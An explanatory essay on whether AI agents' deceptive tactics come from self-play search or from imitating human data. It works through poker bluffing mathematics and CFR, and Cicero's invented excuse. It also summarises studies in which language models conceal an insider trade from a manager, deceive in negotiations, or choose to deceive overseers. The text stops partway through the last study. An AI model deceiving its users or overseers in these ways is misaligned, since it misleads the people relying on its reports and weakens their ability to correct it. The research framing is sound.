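# Where an AI Agent's Deceptive Tactics Come From: Self-Play Search and Imitation of Human Data

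## What are the two sources of an AI agent's deceptive tactics?

An AI agent is a program that chooses actions to reach a goal, such as winning a game or completing a task. Some agents succeed partly by misleading the people or programs they deal with, and these tactics have two main sources. An agent can find a tactic without any human example, by playing against copies of itself and keeping what wins. It can also copy a tactic from records of what people did or wrote.

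Pluribus, a poker program from Facebook's AI laboratory and Carnegie Mellon University, is a standard example of the first source, self-play search. In 2019 it beat professionals at six-player no-limit Texas hold'em, and it sometimes won pots by betting heavily on weak hands until everyone else folded. According to Facebook AI's *Pluribus first AI to beat pros in 6-player poker*, it learned by self-play "with no examples or guidance on strategy". Noam Brown, one of its developers, explained in Popular Science's *Artificial intelligence can now dominate at the poker table* why such bets make money: if a player bets only on good hands, opponents learn to fold whenever that player bets.

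The other case is a chat message from Cicero, a program by the same company (by then renamed Meta) that plays Diplomacy, a board game of conquest in which players negotiate alliances. Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023) recount in *AI Deception* that Cicero once dropped out of a game for ten minutes because its infrastructure failed. When a human player asked where it had been, Cicero replied that it was on the phone with its girlfriend. Planning moves in the game gives a program no reason to invent a girlfriend, but people often make excuses like this, and Cicero's dialogue came from a model trained on people's messages.

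### What counts as deception

Park and colleagues define deception as systematically causing false beliefs in others as a means to some end other than the truth. The word "systematically" excludes accidental errors. The end could be winning a game or pleasing a user, for example.

This definition doesn't require the deceiver to have beliefs or goals. We explain human deceit by what the deceiver believed and wanted, but whether an AI system literally believes or wants anything is controversial. Park and colleagues don't want to delay studying the harm until philosophers settle the question. They think there are good arguments that some systems do have beliefs and goals, but their definition doesn't depend on those arguments. Their reply to sceptics who say that a language model only plays roles is that a model can play a deceptive role and still mislead someone. Researchers who study animal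 behaviour have long faced a similar problem, and they define deception by what a signal does to its receiver. *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?* (2025) uses the same approach.

The drawback of this definition is its breadth. Park and colleagues also count as deceptive a language model that repeats a popular mistake, such as that cracking your knuckles may give you arthritis, because it was trained to predict text, not to be right. They concede that this case is less clear than a poker bluff, and many readers will want to call it an error. In *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, Shkolnikov (2026) grants that the definition is useful for classifying risks but finds it too coarse to explain why a system produced a given output, which seems right. But the breadth is useful for studying origins, because we can agree that a tactic deceives and ask where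 it came from without first deciding what goes on inside the machine.

The rival view is that deception requires intent. Francis Rhys Ward and co-authors published a formal version in 2023, and *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule, 2026) sets it out as three conditions. An agent S deceives a target T about a proposition if S intentionally causes T's decision, T believes the proposition although it is false, and S does not believe it. Ward's earlier paper with Toni and Belardinelli, *A Causal Perspective on AI Deception in Games* (2022), did not require intent.

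"Intentionally" and "believes" are defined here by an agent's behaviour. An agent believes a statement if it acts as though it had observed the statement to be true and would act differently had it observed the statement to be false. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) offers a causal test for intent. An agent intended an outcome if some other action would have been just as good for the agent, had that action been guaranteed to bring about the same outcome. In the paper's example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. He intended to collect the money, because he would leave the garage alone if the money were coming anyway. Destroying the car was a side effect, because he would still light the fire if the car were going to be destroyed anyway.

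A successful poker bluff is deception even on the stricter view, at least when the opponent would have called on seeing the bluffer's weak cards. Suppose a program with a weak hand bets 50 chips into a pot of 100, and its one remaining opponent folds, so the program wins the 100. If checking (passing without a bet) were certain to produce the same fold, it would win the same 100 chips and be just as good as betting. The purpose of the bet was therefore to make the opponent fold. The other two conditions also hold. By folding, the opponent acts as though the program had a strong hand. The program has its own cards as an input, and on this account an agent has no false beliefs about what it directly observes, so it does not believe its hand is strong.

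Park and colleagues list Pluribus's bluffs among their examples of deception. But their definition requires causing a false belief, and it is unclear what false belief a bluff causes in an experienced opponent, who expects bluffs and may know exactly how often they occur.

Sobel (2019), in *Lying and Deception in Games*, has an answer. He calls a message or action deceptive if another one was available that would have left the receiver closer to the truth. Say that half of a player's hands are strong, and that the player bets every strong hand and one weak hand in three. An opponent who knows all this will believe, on seeing a bet, that the hand is strong with probability

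0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 1/3) = 0.75.

Checking would have revealed that the hand was weak. Betting with it instead misleads the opponent, whose estimate of the chance that the hand is strong rises from 50 to 75 per cent, even though the opponent correctly judges how often the player bluffs. Sobel concludes that deception can occur in equilibrium, where each player's strategy is already the best reply to the others'.

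Bluffing is still deceptive even though the rules invite it. Ekman argues in *Lying and Deception* that a bluff is not a lie, because poker players are notified that deception will occur. *The Moral Poker Face* treats bluffing as a type of deception that the game permits and sometimes requires. Both can be right. The players' consent affects whether anyone has been wronged, and perhaps whether a bluff should be called a "lie", but the player who folded the better hand still acted on a false belief about the cards.

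Cicero's excuse is a harder case for the intent view than the innocent-looking bet, which passes the causal test for intent. The excuse is a blatant falsehood, but it may not pass. Park and colleagues explain it by a goal of winning trust. To apply the test, we would need to know whether Cicero would have answered truthfully if the other player would have trusted it either way. If Cicero produced the sentence only because people write such sentences, guaranteed trust would have changed nothing, and there was no intent to deceive. A single transcript can't show which explanation is correct.

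### Bluffs, feints and lies

A bluff is an action that makes a hidden position look different from what it is, such as betting a poor hand or playing a very good one timidly. A feint is a movement that suggests an attack in one place to draw attention from another, as when a player in a war game sends a few units north while the main force waits in the south. A lie is a statement that contradicts the speaker's own information and is meant to be believed.

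All three depend on imperfect information, meaning that some players know things that others do not. In chess, both players see every piece, so neither has a hidden position to misrepresent.

*The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the traditional definition of lying as making a statement one believes to be false to another person, with the intention that this person believe it. A statement needs conventional signs, such as words or semaphore flags, so someone who fakes a limp or pushes chips forward on a bad hand misleads without lying. Some philosophers drop the requirement that the speaker intend to be believed, and say that a witness too frightened to tell the truth lies even with no hope of fooling the court.

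A person can also deceive someone by saying something true. Suppose a man asks his girlfriend whether she has seen her former partner this week. She answers truthfully that her former partner has been ill for two weeks, but doesn't mention that she went on a date with him last night. A false statement can also fail to deceive. Sobel gives the example of an inflated letter of recommendation, which is false as written but deceives nobody once every reader has learned to discount it.

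### How training puts a tactic into an agent

Most of these agents rely on a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation and is usually a neural network. For a particular hand and betting history, a poker policy might assign 20 per cent to folding, 50 per cent to calling and 30 per cent to raising. Training adjusts these probabilities, and an agent has learned to bluff when its policy gives a non-negligible probability to betting on hands that would lose if the players showed their cards.

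In reinforcement learning, an agent acts and receives a reward, and training makes the actions that led to a high reward more likely. In self-play, the agent learns from games against itself or its own earlier versions, so its opponents improve as it does. Training is "from scratch" if it starts from a random policy and uses no human games or text.

Search means working out the consequences of possible actions before choosing one. A program can search during training, during play, or both. Pluribus learned in advance and also searched during play. *Let's Read*, a forum commentary on the scientific paper about Pluribus, describes a "blueprint" strategy that the program computed by self-play without human data and then adapted during live games.

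In imitation learning, developers collect records of human behaviour and train the policy to predict what the human did in each recorded situation. Because the policy is scored on how well it matches the records, it will learn a bluff that loses money if enough of the recorded players made it. Pretraining, the first stage in building a language model, is also imitation. The model learns to predict very large amounts of mostly human text, including sales patter and alibis.

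### Supplying, selecting and timing a tactic

The question of where a deceptive tactic came from has three parts. The first is what supplied the behaviour, so that the agent could produce it at all. The second is what selected it over other behaviours during training. The third is what determines when the agent uses it.

Human data can supply a deceptive tactic that self-play then selects. An imaginary poker program, for example, starts out by imitating records of online games. Some players in those records check a very strong hand, wait for an opponent to bet, and then raise. The trained policy sets the same trap at about the human rate of, say, one suitable hand in twenty. Its developers then switch to self-play. Because the trap wins more chips than a plain bet, reinforcement learning makes it more likely, and after some millions of hands the program uses it in one suitable hand in four.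 The trained policy determines whether the program uses the trap in a given hand, based on the cards and the betting so far.

The starting policy matters here because reward can only strengthen what an agent sometimes does. If that policy almost never checks a strong hand, the agent will rarely be rewarded for this trap and may never learn to use it regularly. But a program that started from random play might have found the same trap without human data. The final behaviour would look alike in both cases, so distinguishing them would require the training history or a second training run without the human records.

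Shkolnikov gives the related example of a person who is told to read out a misleading script. The listener is deceived, but the strategy came from whoever wrote the script. He uses the term "emergence misattribution" for seeing a model deceive in a new setting and concluding that it came up with the strategy independently, when the strategy may have come from its training data or prompt.

Shkolnikov also tried to separate motive from tactic in an experiment with two language models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B. Each played an automated trading system that had traded on a secret tip about a merger and then had to report to a manager. Some prompts supplied only a motive for concealment, telling the system to preserve its gains and that it would lose them if the report named a non-public source. Other prompts also supplied a tactic, telling the model to present the trade as the result of public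 analysis. In this setting, adding the tactic raised the preference for concealment by about 48 percentage points in Gemma and 24 in Qwen over the motive alone. The gap persisted when the models could reason first (about 36 and 29 points, measured before they had settled on an answer in their reasoning). Shkolnikov adds that concealment without any such prompting would not prove that a model had invented the tactic either, since it could have learned it in pretraining.

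In another of his experiments, the preference for concealment was on average 33 points higher in Gemma and 13 points higher in Qwen when the manager did not already know about the tip than when the manager did. The differences were 59 and 25 points with positively worded questions, but only 8 and 1 with negatively worded ones. The direction was the same throughout, so what the manager knew influenced when the models favoured concealment, wherever the tactic came from.

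The source of a deceptive tactic may make a practical difference to its style, transfer or detectability. Tactics from self-play and from human data may differ in form, in frequency, or in how human they look to an opponent. They may also differ in whether they still work against unfamiliar opponents or in tasks outside the agent's training, and in how easily an opponent, a human judge or a monitoring program can detect the deception.

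## How can an agent learn to bluff without seeing a human do it?

An agent can learn to bluff without an example if its starting policy sometimes bluffs by chance and training then rewards the bluff. A poker game with a three-card deck is small enough that one can follow this process by hand. The mathematician Kuhn solved the game completely in *A Simplified Two-Person Poker* (1950).

### Why bluffing pays in a three-card game

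The deck holds a jack, a queen and a king. Two players each put one chip (the ante) into the pot and receive one card, and the third card stays hidden. The first player either checks or bets one more chip. If the first player bets, the second can fold and lose the ante, or call by matching the bet, in which case the higher card wins. If the first player checks, the second can also check, in which case the higher card wins, or bet one chip. The first player must then call or fold. The winner gains two chips if a player calls a bet and one chip otherwise.

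A jack can never win a showdown, so betting it is a bluff. Checking a king hides strength instead, and Kuhn called this "underbidding".

In equilibrium, the first player bets a jack with some probability *a* between 0 and 1/3, bets a king with probability 3*a*, and always checks a queen. If the first player checks and the opponent bets, the first player folds a jack, calls with a king, and calls with a queen with probability *a* + 1/3. The opponent's only equilibrium strategy is to always bet or call with a king, call a bet with a queen one time in three, and bet a jack one time in three after a check.

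If *a* = 1/3, the first player bets every king and one jack in three. An opponent who holds the queen and faces a bet knows that the other card is a jack or a king, which were equally likely to be dealt. The chance that the bet is a bluff is 1/4, as it was for the earlier player who bet every strong hand and one weak hand in three.

Calling wins two chips a quarter of the time and loses two chips otherwise, for an average of 1/4 × 2 − 3/4 × 2 = −1. Folding also loses one chip, so the opponent is indifferent between calling and folding, even if it knows the full strategy. Any other *a* above zero gives the same result, because the ratio is always one bluff to three bets with a king.

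The opponent's calling rate also makes the first player indifferent between betting and checking with a jack. A bet with the jack loses two chips to a king. Against a queen, it loses two chips a third of the time and wins one chip two thirds of the time, for an average of zero. Overall, betting the jack loses one chip on average, the same as checking it.

So in equilibrium the bluff gains nothing on the hand where it happens, but it helps the player win more with the king. If the first player always bet the king and never the jack, the opponent would fold the queen to every bet, and the king would earn only one chip. Even if this first player played the queen as well as possible, they would lose 1/9 of a chip per hand to an opponent who had worked out the strategy.

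In equilibrium the first player loses only half as much. Against the opponent's equilibrium strategy, a jack loses 1 on average, a queen loses 1/3 and a king wins 7/6, so the game is worth

(−1 − 1/3 + 7/6) / 3 = −1/18

to the first player. The difference between 1/9 and 1/18 is the honest bettor's exploitability, meaning the amount that a best-responding opponent can gain beyond the value of the game.

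The first player can avoid bluffing without this extra loss by setting *a* to 0, but must then check every king as well. The opponent can't avoid it, because their only equilibrium strategy includes bluffs. Kuhn found that when the bet is raised to twice the ante, optimal play no longer contains any bluffs. A bluff with the jack then loses three antes to a king and wins one from a queen, even if the queen always folds. The average result is a loss of one ante, the same as giving up.

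### Learning from regret

Kuhn found these strategies by analysing the game, but a program can get close to them by playing against itself and tracking each action's regret, which is how much better that action would have done than the strategy the program used. Regret matching, which Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell introduced in 2000, chooses each action with probability proportional to its accumulated positive regret.

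*An Introduction to Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (Neller and Lanctot, 2013) illustrates the rule with rock-paper-scissors. A player who loses a dollar with rock against paper would have drawn with paper and won with scissors. The regrets are 1 for paper and 2 for scissors, so in the next game the player chooses paper with probability 1/3 and scissors with probability 2/3. Suppose the player chooses scissors and the opponent plays rock. This adds 1 to the regret for rock and 2 to the regret for paper. The totals for rock, paper and scissors are now 1, 3 and 2, so the next probabilities are 1/6, 1/2 and 1/3.

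Poker needs an extension of this rule, because a hand involves several decisions and hidden cards. Counterfactual regret minimization (CFR) applies regret matching separately to every situation that a player can tell apart, which means each combination of the player's own card and the betting so far. Kuhn poker has 12 of these. One round of CFR works as follows:

1. In each situation, the program turns the positive regret totals into action probabilities. If there are none, it gives every action the same probability.
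2. It works out what each action would earn on average if both players followed their current strategies afterwards.
3. It subtracts the average earnings of the current strategy in that situation. The difference is the action's regret for this round.
4. It multiplies the regret by the probability that the deal and the opponent's actions lead to this situation, and adds the result to the total.

The weight in the last step is "counterfactual" because it leaves out the player's own probability of reaching the situation. The program evaluates the situation as if the player had tried to reach it, so it also learns about lines of play that its current strategy avoids.

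Suppose that both players start at random, choosing each available action half the time, and that the first player holds the jack. If the first player bets, they lose two chips when the opponent calls and win one when the opponent folds, so betting is worth an average of (−2 + 1)/2 = −0.5 chips. If the first player checks, the opponent checks half the time, and the first player loses one chip. The opponent bets the other half of the time, and the first player then folds for −1 or calls for −2, an average of −1.5. Checking is therefore worth an average of (−1 − 1.5)/2 = −1.25 chips.

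The random strategy earns the average of these two values, −0.875. Betting therefore has a regret of +0.375 and checking −0.375. Only betting has a positive total regret, so in the second round the program bluffs with every jack.

The same update makes the opponent call with every queen, because against random bets calling with the queen breaks even and folding loses one chip. Bluffing with the jack then loses two chips every time, while checking and folding loses one. The regret for checking rises by 1, from −0.375 to 0.625, and the regret for betting stays at 0.375, so in the third round the program bluffs with 37.5 per cent of its jacks. The opponent is still calling with every queen, so in the fourth round the program doesn't bluff at all.

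Bluffing returns once the opponent starts folding queens again. The strategy keeps swinging like this from round to round, but in two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss, the average over all rounds approaches an equilibrium. Neller and Lanctot stress that the final round's strategy is not the one to use.

The program never represents a lie or the opponent's belief. It stores totals for "bet" and "check". It first bluffs because its starting policy is random, and it keeps bluffing because doing so wins chips. Its card and the betting determine when it bluffs. People supplied the rules of the game but no examples of how to play.

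Learning by trial and error can also miss a useful tactic. Hurwitz and Marwala (2007), in *Learning to Bluff*, trained agents on Lerpa, a card game in which each player first decides whether to play the hand or fold. In a trial against three opponents that played at random, their learning agent lost chips at first, found that folding lost none, and soon stopped playing, so it could learn nothing more about playing. Forcing it to play its first 200 hands solved the problem. Hurwitz and Marwala report that their agents learned to bluff "without outside prompting" and to call each other's bluffs. CFR is less prone to this problem because it works out the value of actions that it didn't take.

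### From three cards to Texas hold'em

Two-player no-limit Texas hold'em has about 10¹⁶¹ decision points, too many to visit even once. Poker programs dealt with this by solving a simplified game in advance and working out finer details during play.

DeepStack and Libratus both beat professionals at two-player poker. DeepStack recalculated its strategy as each hand went on, and in the early betting rounds it used a neural network to estimate the value of positions further ahead. Brown and Sandholm (2017), who built Libratus at Carnegie Mellon University, note that DeepStack's opponents were not specialists in the two-player game. Libratus played four specialists over 120,000 hands in January 2017 and beat each of them.

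Libratus first computed a strategy for a smaller version of the game, which grouped similar hands and allowed only certain bet sizes, by playing simulated hands against itself with a form of CFR that samples parts of the game. From the third betting round on, it solved the rest of the hand again in more detail. The new solution had to fit the strategy for the whole game, because in poker the value of an action depends on how often the player takes it. For example, a bet with a weak hand works only if the player makes the same bet with enough strong hands.

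According to Brown and Sandholm, the techniques in Libratus use no human data. But people influenced what the program computed during the match. Each night it identified the opening-round bet sizes its opponents had used most, chose some that its strategy didn't cover, and used self-play to calculate responses to them. Its designers also had it vary its bet sizes at random by up to 8 per cent between hands, so that opponents had to keep adapting. An observer could easily mistake this programmed variation for something Libratus had learned.

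Pluribus extended the approach to six players, again without human data. Brown and Sandholm report in *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* that computing its basic strategy took eight days on one 64-core server and cost an estimated $144. In the main test, five professionals at a time played against one copy of Pluribus for 10,000 hands. After a statistical correction for luck, Pluribus won an average of 0.048 big blinds per hand, with a standard error of 0.025. A big blind is the larger of the two forced bets. Brown and Sandholm consider this a very high win rate against such players.

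When Pluribus searches during a hand, it calculates what it would do with every combination of cards it could hold before acting on its actual cards, so that its bets don't give them away. The search also assumes that each player can stay with the basic strategy later in the hand or switch to a version that folds, calls or raises more often. A plan would do badly if it bluffed too often against opponents who call more or too rarely against opponents who fold more.

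CFR isn't guaranteed to find an equilibrium in games with more than two players, so the evidence for Pluribus's strength is its results. They show that self-play can produce a very strong bluffing strategy without human examples, but not that Pluribus bluffs at the optimal rate.

Brown and Sandholm found that Pluribus makes "donk bets" far more often than professionals do. A donk bet means ending one betting round with a call and then opening the next with a bet, and most human players avoid it as a weak move, according to Carnegie Mellon University. Early in self-play, Pluribus tried "limping", which means entering a hand by only matching the big blind, but it gradually dropped the move. Professionals also consider limping a mistake for everyone except the player who has already paid half the big blind, which shows that a program can play like a human without having copied one.

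### Self-play with policy gradients

CFR keeps a separate record for each situation or group of situations. Policy-gradient methods, a common type of reinforcement learning, instead adjust a neural-network policy directly from the results of many games. Researchers long doubted that these methods would work in games with hidden information.

The difficulty is that training can swing between too much bluffing and too little, as it did in Kuhn poker. If bluffs succeed, both copies of the policy bluff more. Calling then becomes profitable, bluffs start to fail, and the policy stops bluffing. Copies that never face a bluff learn to fold, so bluffs succeed again and the cycle repeats. CFR solves this by averaging its strategy over all rounds, but the latest version of a neural network may be at any point in the cycle.

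Regularization can dampen the cycle. One method, magnetic mirror descent, chooses the new policy that maximizes

expected reward − α × KL(new, reference) − (1/η) × KL(new, current).

KL measures how far one set of action probabilities is from another. The first penalty pulls the policy towards a reference, which can be uniformly random play, and a larger α strengthens this pull. The second penalty limits how much the policy changes in one update, and a larger η allows a bigger change.

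When both players start by acting at random, betting with a jack is worth 0.75 chips more than checking. With uniform play as the reference, α = 0.5 and η = 1, the formula makes betting e^(0.75/1.5), or about 1.65, times as likely as checking. The policy therefore bluffs with about 62 per cent of its jacks, whereas regret matching went straight to 100 per cent. This smaller change lets the opponent adjust before the policy has gone too far.

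*Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) describes Ataraxos, a program that beat a multiple world champion at the board game Stratego. Its training starts with strong regularization and large updates, then reduces both over time. The large updates speed up early progress. Regularization has to weaken later because a strong pull towards the reference policy would make the final policy worse.

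This approach also has some theoretical support. Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar (2024) proved in *A Policy-Gradient Approach to Solving Imperfect-Information Games with Best-Iterate Convergence* that a policy-gradient method in self-play can approach an equilibrium of the regularized game. "Best-iterate" means that the guarantee applies to the best policy reached during training, so the policies don't need to be averaged. The result covers two-player games in which one side's gain is the other's loss.

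Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025) made the broadest comparison in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, running seven training methods on five games. The games were a version of liar's dice, in which players make claims about dice, some of which they can't see, and four hidden-move versions of tic-tac-toe and the connection game Hex. They tried 50 settings for each method in each game, then retrained the best five with new random seeds, for 7,000 runs in total. They calculated the exact exploitability of every final policy.

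Three general policy-gradient methods did best overall. Methods based on CFR or on repeated best responses to earlier policies did not beat them, and mostly did clearly worse. This is good evidence that a learner can play such games well without methods designed for hidden information. Rudolph and colleagues caution that four of the games are similar, and that they tested only one method from each specialized family, with 10 million steps per run. None of the games was poker. The CFR method they tested used a neural network, so the result doesn't count against the kind of CFR that produced Pluribus. Exploitability measures how well a policy holds up against a perfect opponent, not how often it bluffs.

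### Different learners, different bluffs

*Analysis of Bluffing by DQN and CFR in Leduc Hold'em Poker* (Začiragić, Plaat and Batenburg, 2025) counted bluffs by two agents. Leduc hold'em is a small two-player poker game with one private card each, one shared card and two betting rounds. The study used a full 52-card deck instead of the usual six cards. One agent used CFR, and the other was a deep Q-network (DQN), a reinforcement learner that estimates the future reward of each action and normally takes the one with the highest estimate. The two trained against each other for 100,000 games and then played another 100,000 for the analysis.

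Both agents bluffed. CFR bluffed more often, but their success rates were similar. When any raise with an unpaired card below a ten was counted as a bluff, the opponent folded to 36 per cent of CFR's bluffs and 34 per cent of DQN's. Under a stricter statistical test, which compared each raise with the hands usually held when making it, the figures were 37 per cent for CFR and 39 per cent for DQN.

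Začiragić and colleagues suggest that CFR bluffs more because it must remain unpredictable, while DQN bluffs only when it estimates that betting is the better action. This is plausible because an agent that always takes its highest-valued action can't deliberately mix two actions in the same situation. If it held a jack in the second seat of Kuhn poker and its opponent checked, it would bluff either always or never, whereas the equilibrium rate is one in three.

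The agents also seemed to bluff with different cards, but how different depends on the definition of a bluff. Under the simple rule, CFR bluffed most often with sevens, eights and nines, and DQN with fours and fives. Under the statistical test, the cards were much closer, with CFR bluffing most often with fives, sixes and sevens, and DQN with fives and sixes. The simple rule probably counts some ordinary bets as bluffs. A nine beats seven of the other twelve ranks if nobody makes a pair, so raising with it before the shared card appears may just be a bet on a decent hand.

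Začiragić and colleagues also acknowledge that training was too short for CFR to reach an equilibrium. Each agent had adapted to the other, and either might have bluffed at a different rate if it had trained against copies of itself. The study is therefore better evidence that agents trained without human examples can differ in how they bluff than of how much CFR or DQN bluffs in general.

Longer training wouldn't necessarily make such agents bluff alike, because self-play has no single bluffing style to converge on. In Kuhn poker, for example, one perfect first player bluffs with a jack a third of the time and another never does, yet both lose an average of 1/18 of a chip per hand to a perfect opponent.

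## How does copying human data give an agent deceptive tactics?

An imitation learner gets its tactics by predicting people, and the usual measure of its error on one recorded decision is

−log(probability that the policy gave to the person's action),

and training pushes down the sum of these errors over all the records. Winnings don't appear in the formula. Suppose the records contain 100 hands of Kuhn poker in which the first player held a jack, and in 50 of them the player bet it. If the policy bets the jack with probability *p*, the total error is −50 log *p* − 50 log(1 − *p*), which is smallest at *p* = 1/2. The answer would be the same if opponents had called every one of those bluffs.

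Copying can even produce a strategy that no recorded player used. If one player in three always bets the jack and the others never do, a policy that doesn't distinguish between players will bet it a third of the time. This matches the equilibrium rate for someone who bets every king, but only by coincidence, because a different mix of players would have produced a different rate.

### What a copied bluffing rate costs

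This example shows how a player can do worse by copying the wrong people. The first player follows the equilibrium with *a* = 1/3, except in how often it bets a jack. It bets every king and checks every queen. If the opponent bets after a check, it calls with a queen two times in three and folds a jack. One policy has copied people who never bluff with a jack, and another has copied people who bluff with it half the time. The opponent knows the policy and plays the best response.

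The six possible deals are equally likely. The table gives the first player's average result in chips for each.

| First player's card, opponent's card | Never bets the jack | Bets it 1/3 of the time | Bets it 1/2 of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jack, queen | −1 | −4/3 | −3/2 |
| Jack, king | −1 | −4/3 | −3/2 |
| Queen, jack | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Queen, king | −5/3 | −5/3 | −5/3 |
| King, jack | +1 | +1 | +1 |
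| King, queen | +1 | +2 | +2 |
| Average per hand | −1/9 | −1/18 | −1/9 |

The player who never bluffs uses the same strategy as the honest bettor described earlier. When this player holds the king against a queen, they win only one chip. Their results across the six possible deals add up to −2/3 of a chip, an average of −1/9 per hand.

Against the player who bluffs half the time, a bet comes from a jack with probability 1/3 when the opponent holds the queen. Calling then averages 1/3 × 2 − 2/3 × 2 = −2/3, which is better than losing one chip by folding. The opponent therefore calls with every queen. The king gets its second chip, but the jack loses an extra chip every time the player bets it, and the total is again −2/3. (At the equilibrium rate the opponent is indifferent between calling and folding the queen, and the table assumes a call.)

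Compared with the equilibrium rate, the first copied policy bluffs too little by 1/3 and the second too much by 1/6, but both lose the same amount. In this game, bluffing too often therefore loses twice as much as bluffing too rarely by the same margin, so it is safer to copy timid people than bold ones.

The opponent has to know about the flaw to profit from it. Against someone who plays the equilibrium strategy, all three policies lose 1/18 of a chip per hand, because betting the jack and checking it are worth the same against that strategy. A copier with a poor bluffing rate can therefore look sound until it plays an opponent who adjusts.

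### When the record leaves out the reason

Whether a bet is a bluff depends on the player's hidden card. A player who follows the equilibrium above bets every king, a third of the jacks and no queens, which comes to 4/9 of all hands. If a copier is trained on records that list this player's bets but not the cards, it will bet 4/9 of the time whatever it holds. It matches the player's overall betting frequency, but it checks more than half of its kings and bets many of its queens. Even if it plays all its later decisions by the equilibrium rule, it loses 17/81 of a chip (about 0.21) per hand to a best response, nearly four times the equilibrium loss.

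The private reason for a deception is missing from the data more often for written lies than for poker bets, because writers seldom state it. "Sorry, your email went to my spam folder" reads the same whether or not it is true. A model trained on thousands of such messages can learn that people send them after a late reply, but not which writers had really found the email in their spam folder. It may then produce the sentence whenever someone complains about a late reply, even if it has no spam folder and nothing to hide. Cicero's excuse about a girlfriend seems to be a lie copied in this way, without the reason a person would have had for telling it.

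Text does contain some clues to the reason. In *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) proposed that unreliable writers have recognisable features in common, and that a model learns to infer what sort of writer produced the text it is continuing. In support, they could predict whether a model's answer would be truthful from its internal state before it answered. They also found that training a model on one set of facts made it more truthful about unrelated topics.

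An agent that imitates human data can also learn to change its behavior under conditions nobody would choose. Park and colleagues describe an experiment in which language models gave less accurate answers to users whose profiles described them as very uneducated. They attribute this to the models imitating a pattern in ordinary text, where a badly written question is more likely to get a poor answer.

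An agent can learn when to deceive much more easily if the data it copies includes the reason for the deception. Park and colleagues also mention a system that Shibata and co-authors trained on logs of people playing Werewolf, a party game in which killers hide among villagers and try to talk their way out of suspicion. If a log shows each player's role, an agent can learn that killers deny everything, and use those denials only when it is a killer.

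### Why a lie in English needs human data

A bet can put pressure on an opponent who shares no language with the bettor, because the rules determine what happens to the chips, but words work only on listeners who already give them a meaning. Suppose two agents learn a war game by self-play from scratch and can send each other English words. The rules don't distinguish "attack" from "retreat", so swapping the two words in everything both agents send and receive would leave every game and its rewards unchanged. Training therefore doesn't favor the English meanings. The agents might develop a private code and even deceive each other in it, but they couldn't lie to a human who joined the game.

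Self-play gives pure opponents no reason to develop a code. Suppose Kuhn poker had an extra rule that the first player must announce a card, truthfully or not, before acting. This player can announce "king" on every hand and then play the equilibrium strategy, which guarantees an average loss of no more than 1/18 per hand. The opponent can ignore the announcements and play their own equilibrium strategy, which guarantees that the first player loses at least that much on average. So the announcements can't improve either player's result in equilibrium, and they carry no information that the opponent could profit from. If announcing "king" made opponents fold more often, players with a jack would announce it too, until the announcement no longer carried any information about the card.

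Talk can matter when the players' interests partly overlap, as they do between allies in Diplomacy. The listener then has a reason to pay attention, so a false message can deceive them.

People at real poker tables also react to talk, regardless of what equilibrium play prescribes. To exploit that, a program has to know how people speak and what they tend to believe, which it can learn only from human text or contact with humans.

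An agent trained on human data need not copy its lies from that data. A program could learn what "I will defend your border" means from entirely honest human messages. A planner searching for a winning plan could then choose the sentence because it is false and the neighbour will believe it.

### Three sources of falsehood in a language model

Language models learn from so much human writing that the same model can say something false because people often say it, because the model is playing a character who would say it, or because the statement serves a goal in the prompt.

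The simplest case is the repetition of common falsehoods. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) contains 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a popular misconception. The best model at the time answered 58 per cent of them truthfully, compared with 94 per cent for humans, and the largest models were generally the least truthful. We would expect this from copying, because a model that predicts human text better also predicts human mistakes better. *Truthful AI* (2021) contrasts such answers with errors in arithmetic, which are failures to predict well and should become rarer as models grow. A model that repeats a misconception is lying only if its own information contradicts it.

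Playing a character is harder to separate from pursuing a goal, because the same prompt usually supplies both. One test is to make the lie lose money. In a further experiment with his simulated trading system, Shkolnikov told the model that its objective was to maximise quarterly returns, and varied whether hiding the insider tip would preserve the gains or forfeit them. A model pursuing the objective should become more open when concealment forfeits the gains. Instead, the instruction raised the preference for concealment in both cases, by 12 percentage points in Gemma and 9 in Qwen when hiding the tip preserved the gains, and by 3 and 4 points when it forfeited them.

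This looks more like a model imitating the greedy traders in fiction and news reports than one working out how to make money. But the evidence is weak, and Shkolnikov calls the comparison exploratory because his checks on whether the models had registered the payoffs fell below his standard in these conditions.

Other studies provide better evidence of lies that serve a goal. In *The Point of No Return*, Merrill and Srivastava (2026) put four reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer, in five situations where deception would help but the models weren't told to deceive. In one, a job candidate can exaggerate a competing offer. In another, a car seller knows about defects that the buyer doesn't.

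Merrill and Srivastava cut off each model's reasoning after various sentences and had the model finish it 50 times from each point. In 16 to 58 per cent of the deceptive runs, depending on the model, they found a single sentence that raised the chance of a deceptive ending by more than 30 percentage points. The first such sentence came, on average, around 60 per cent of the way through the reasoning. In those runs, the outcome depended on the model's own reasoning and not on the prompt alone.

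Some of the labels are too broad and can count mistakes as deception. In one of the five situations, a guide to a maze earns money for every instruction, and any recommendation off the shortest path counts as deceptive, even if a small model has only misread the map.

*Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) avoids this problem by checking that the model knows what a customer is entitled to before scoring what it tells the customer. Of eighteen models, some rarely made false claims when they had only an incentive to, while others made them in several domains. Most models made false claims substantially more often when explicitly instructed to deceive.

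Even when researchers have thoroughly verified that an agent lied, the lie may come from pretraining, since people have written a great deal about tricks such as inventing a rival job offer. To find out what the human text contributed, researchers have to change that text and train the agent again.

### Experiments that change the training text

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, did this from the beginning of training. They pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) and varied only the text about AI. For one model they filtered out most of this text. For two others they left it in and added synthetic documents, about 1 per cent of the total, in which AI systems behaved badly for one model and well for the other. They then tested the models with two-option questions in which an AI could, for example, deceive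 its overseers or seize resources.

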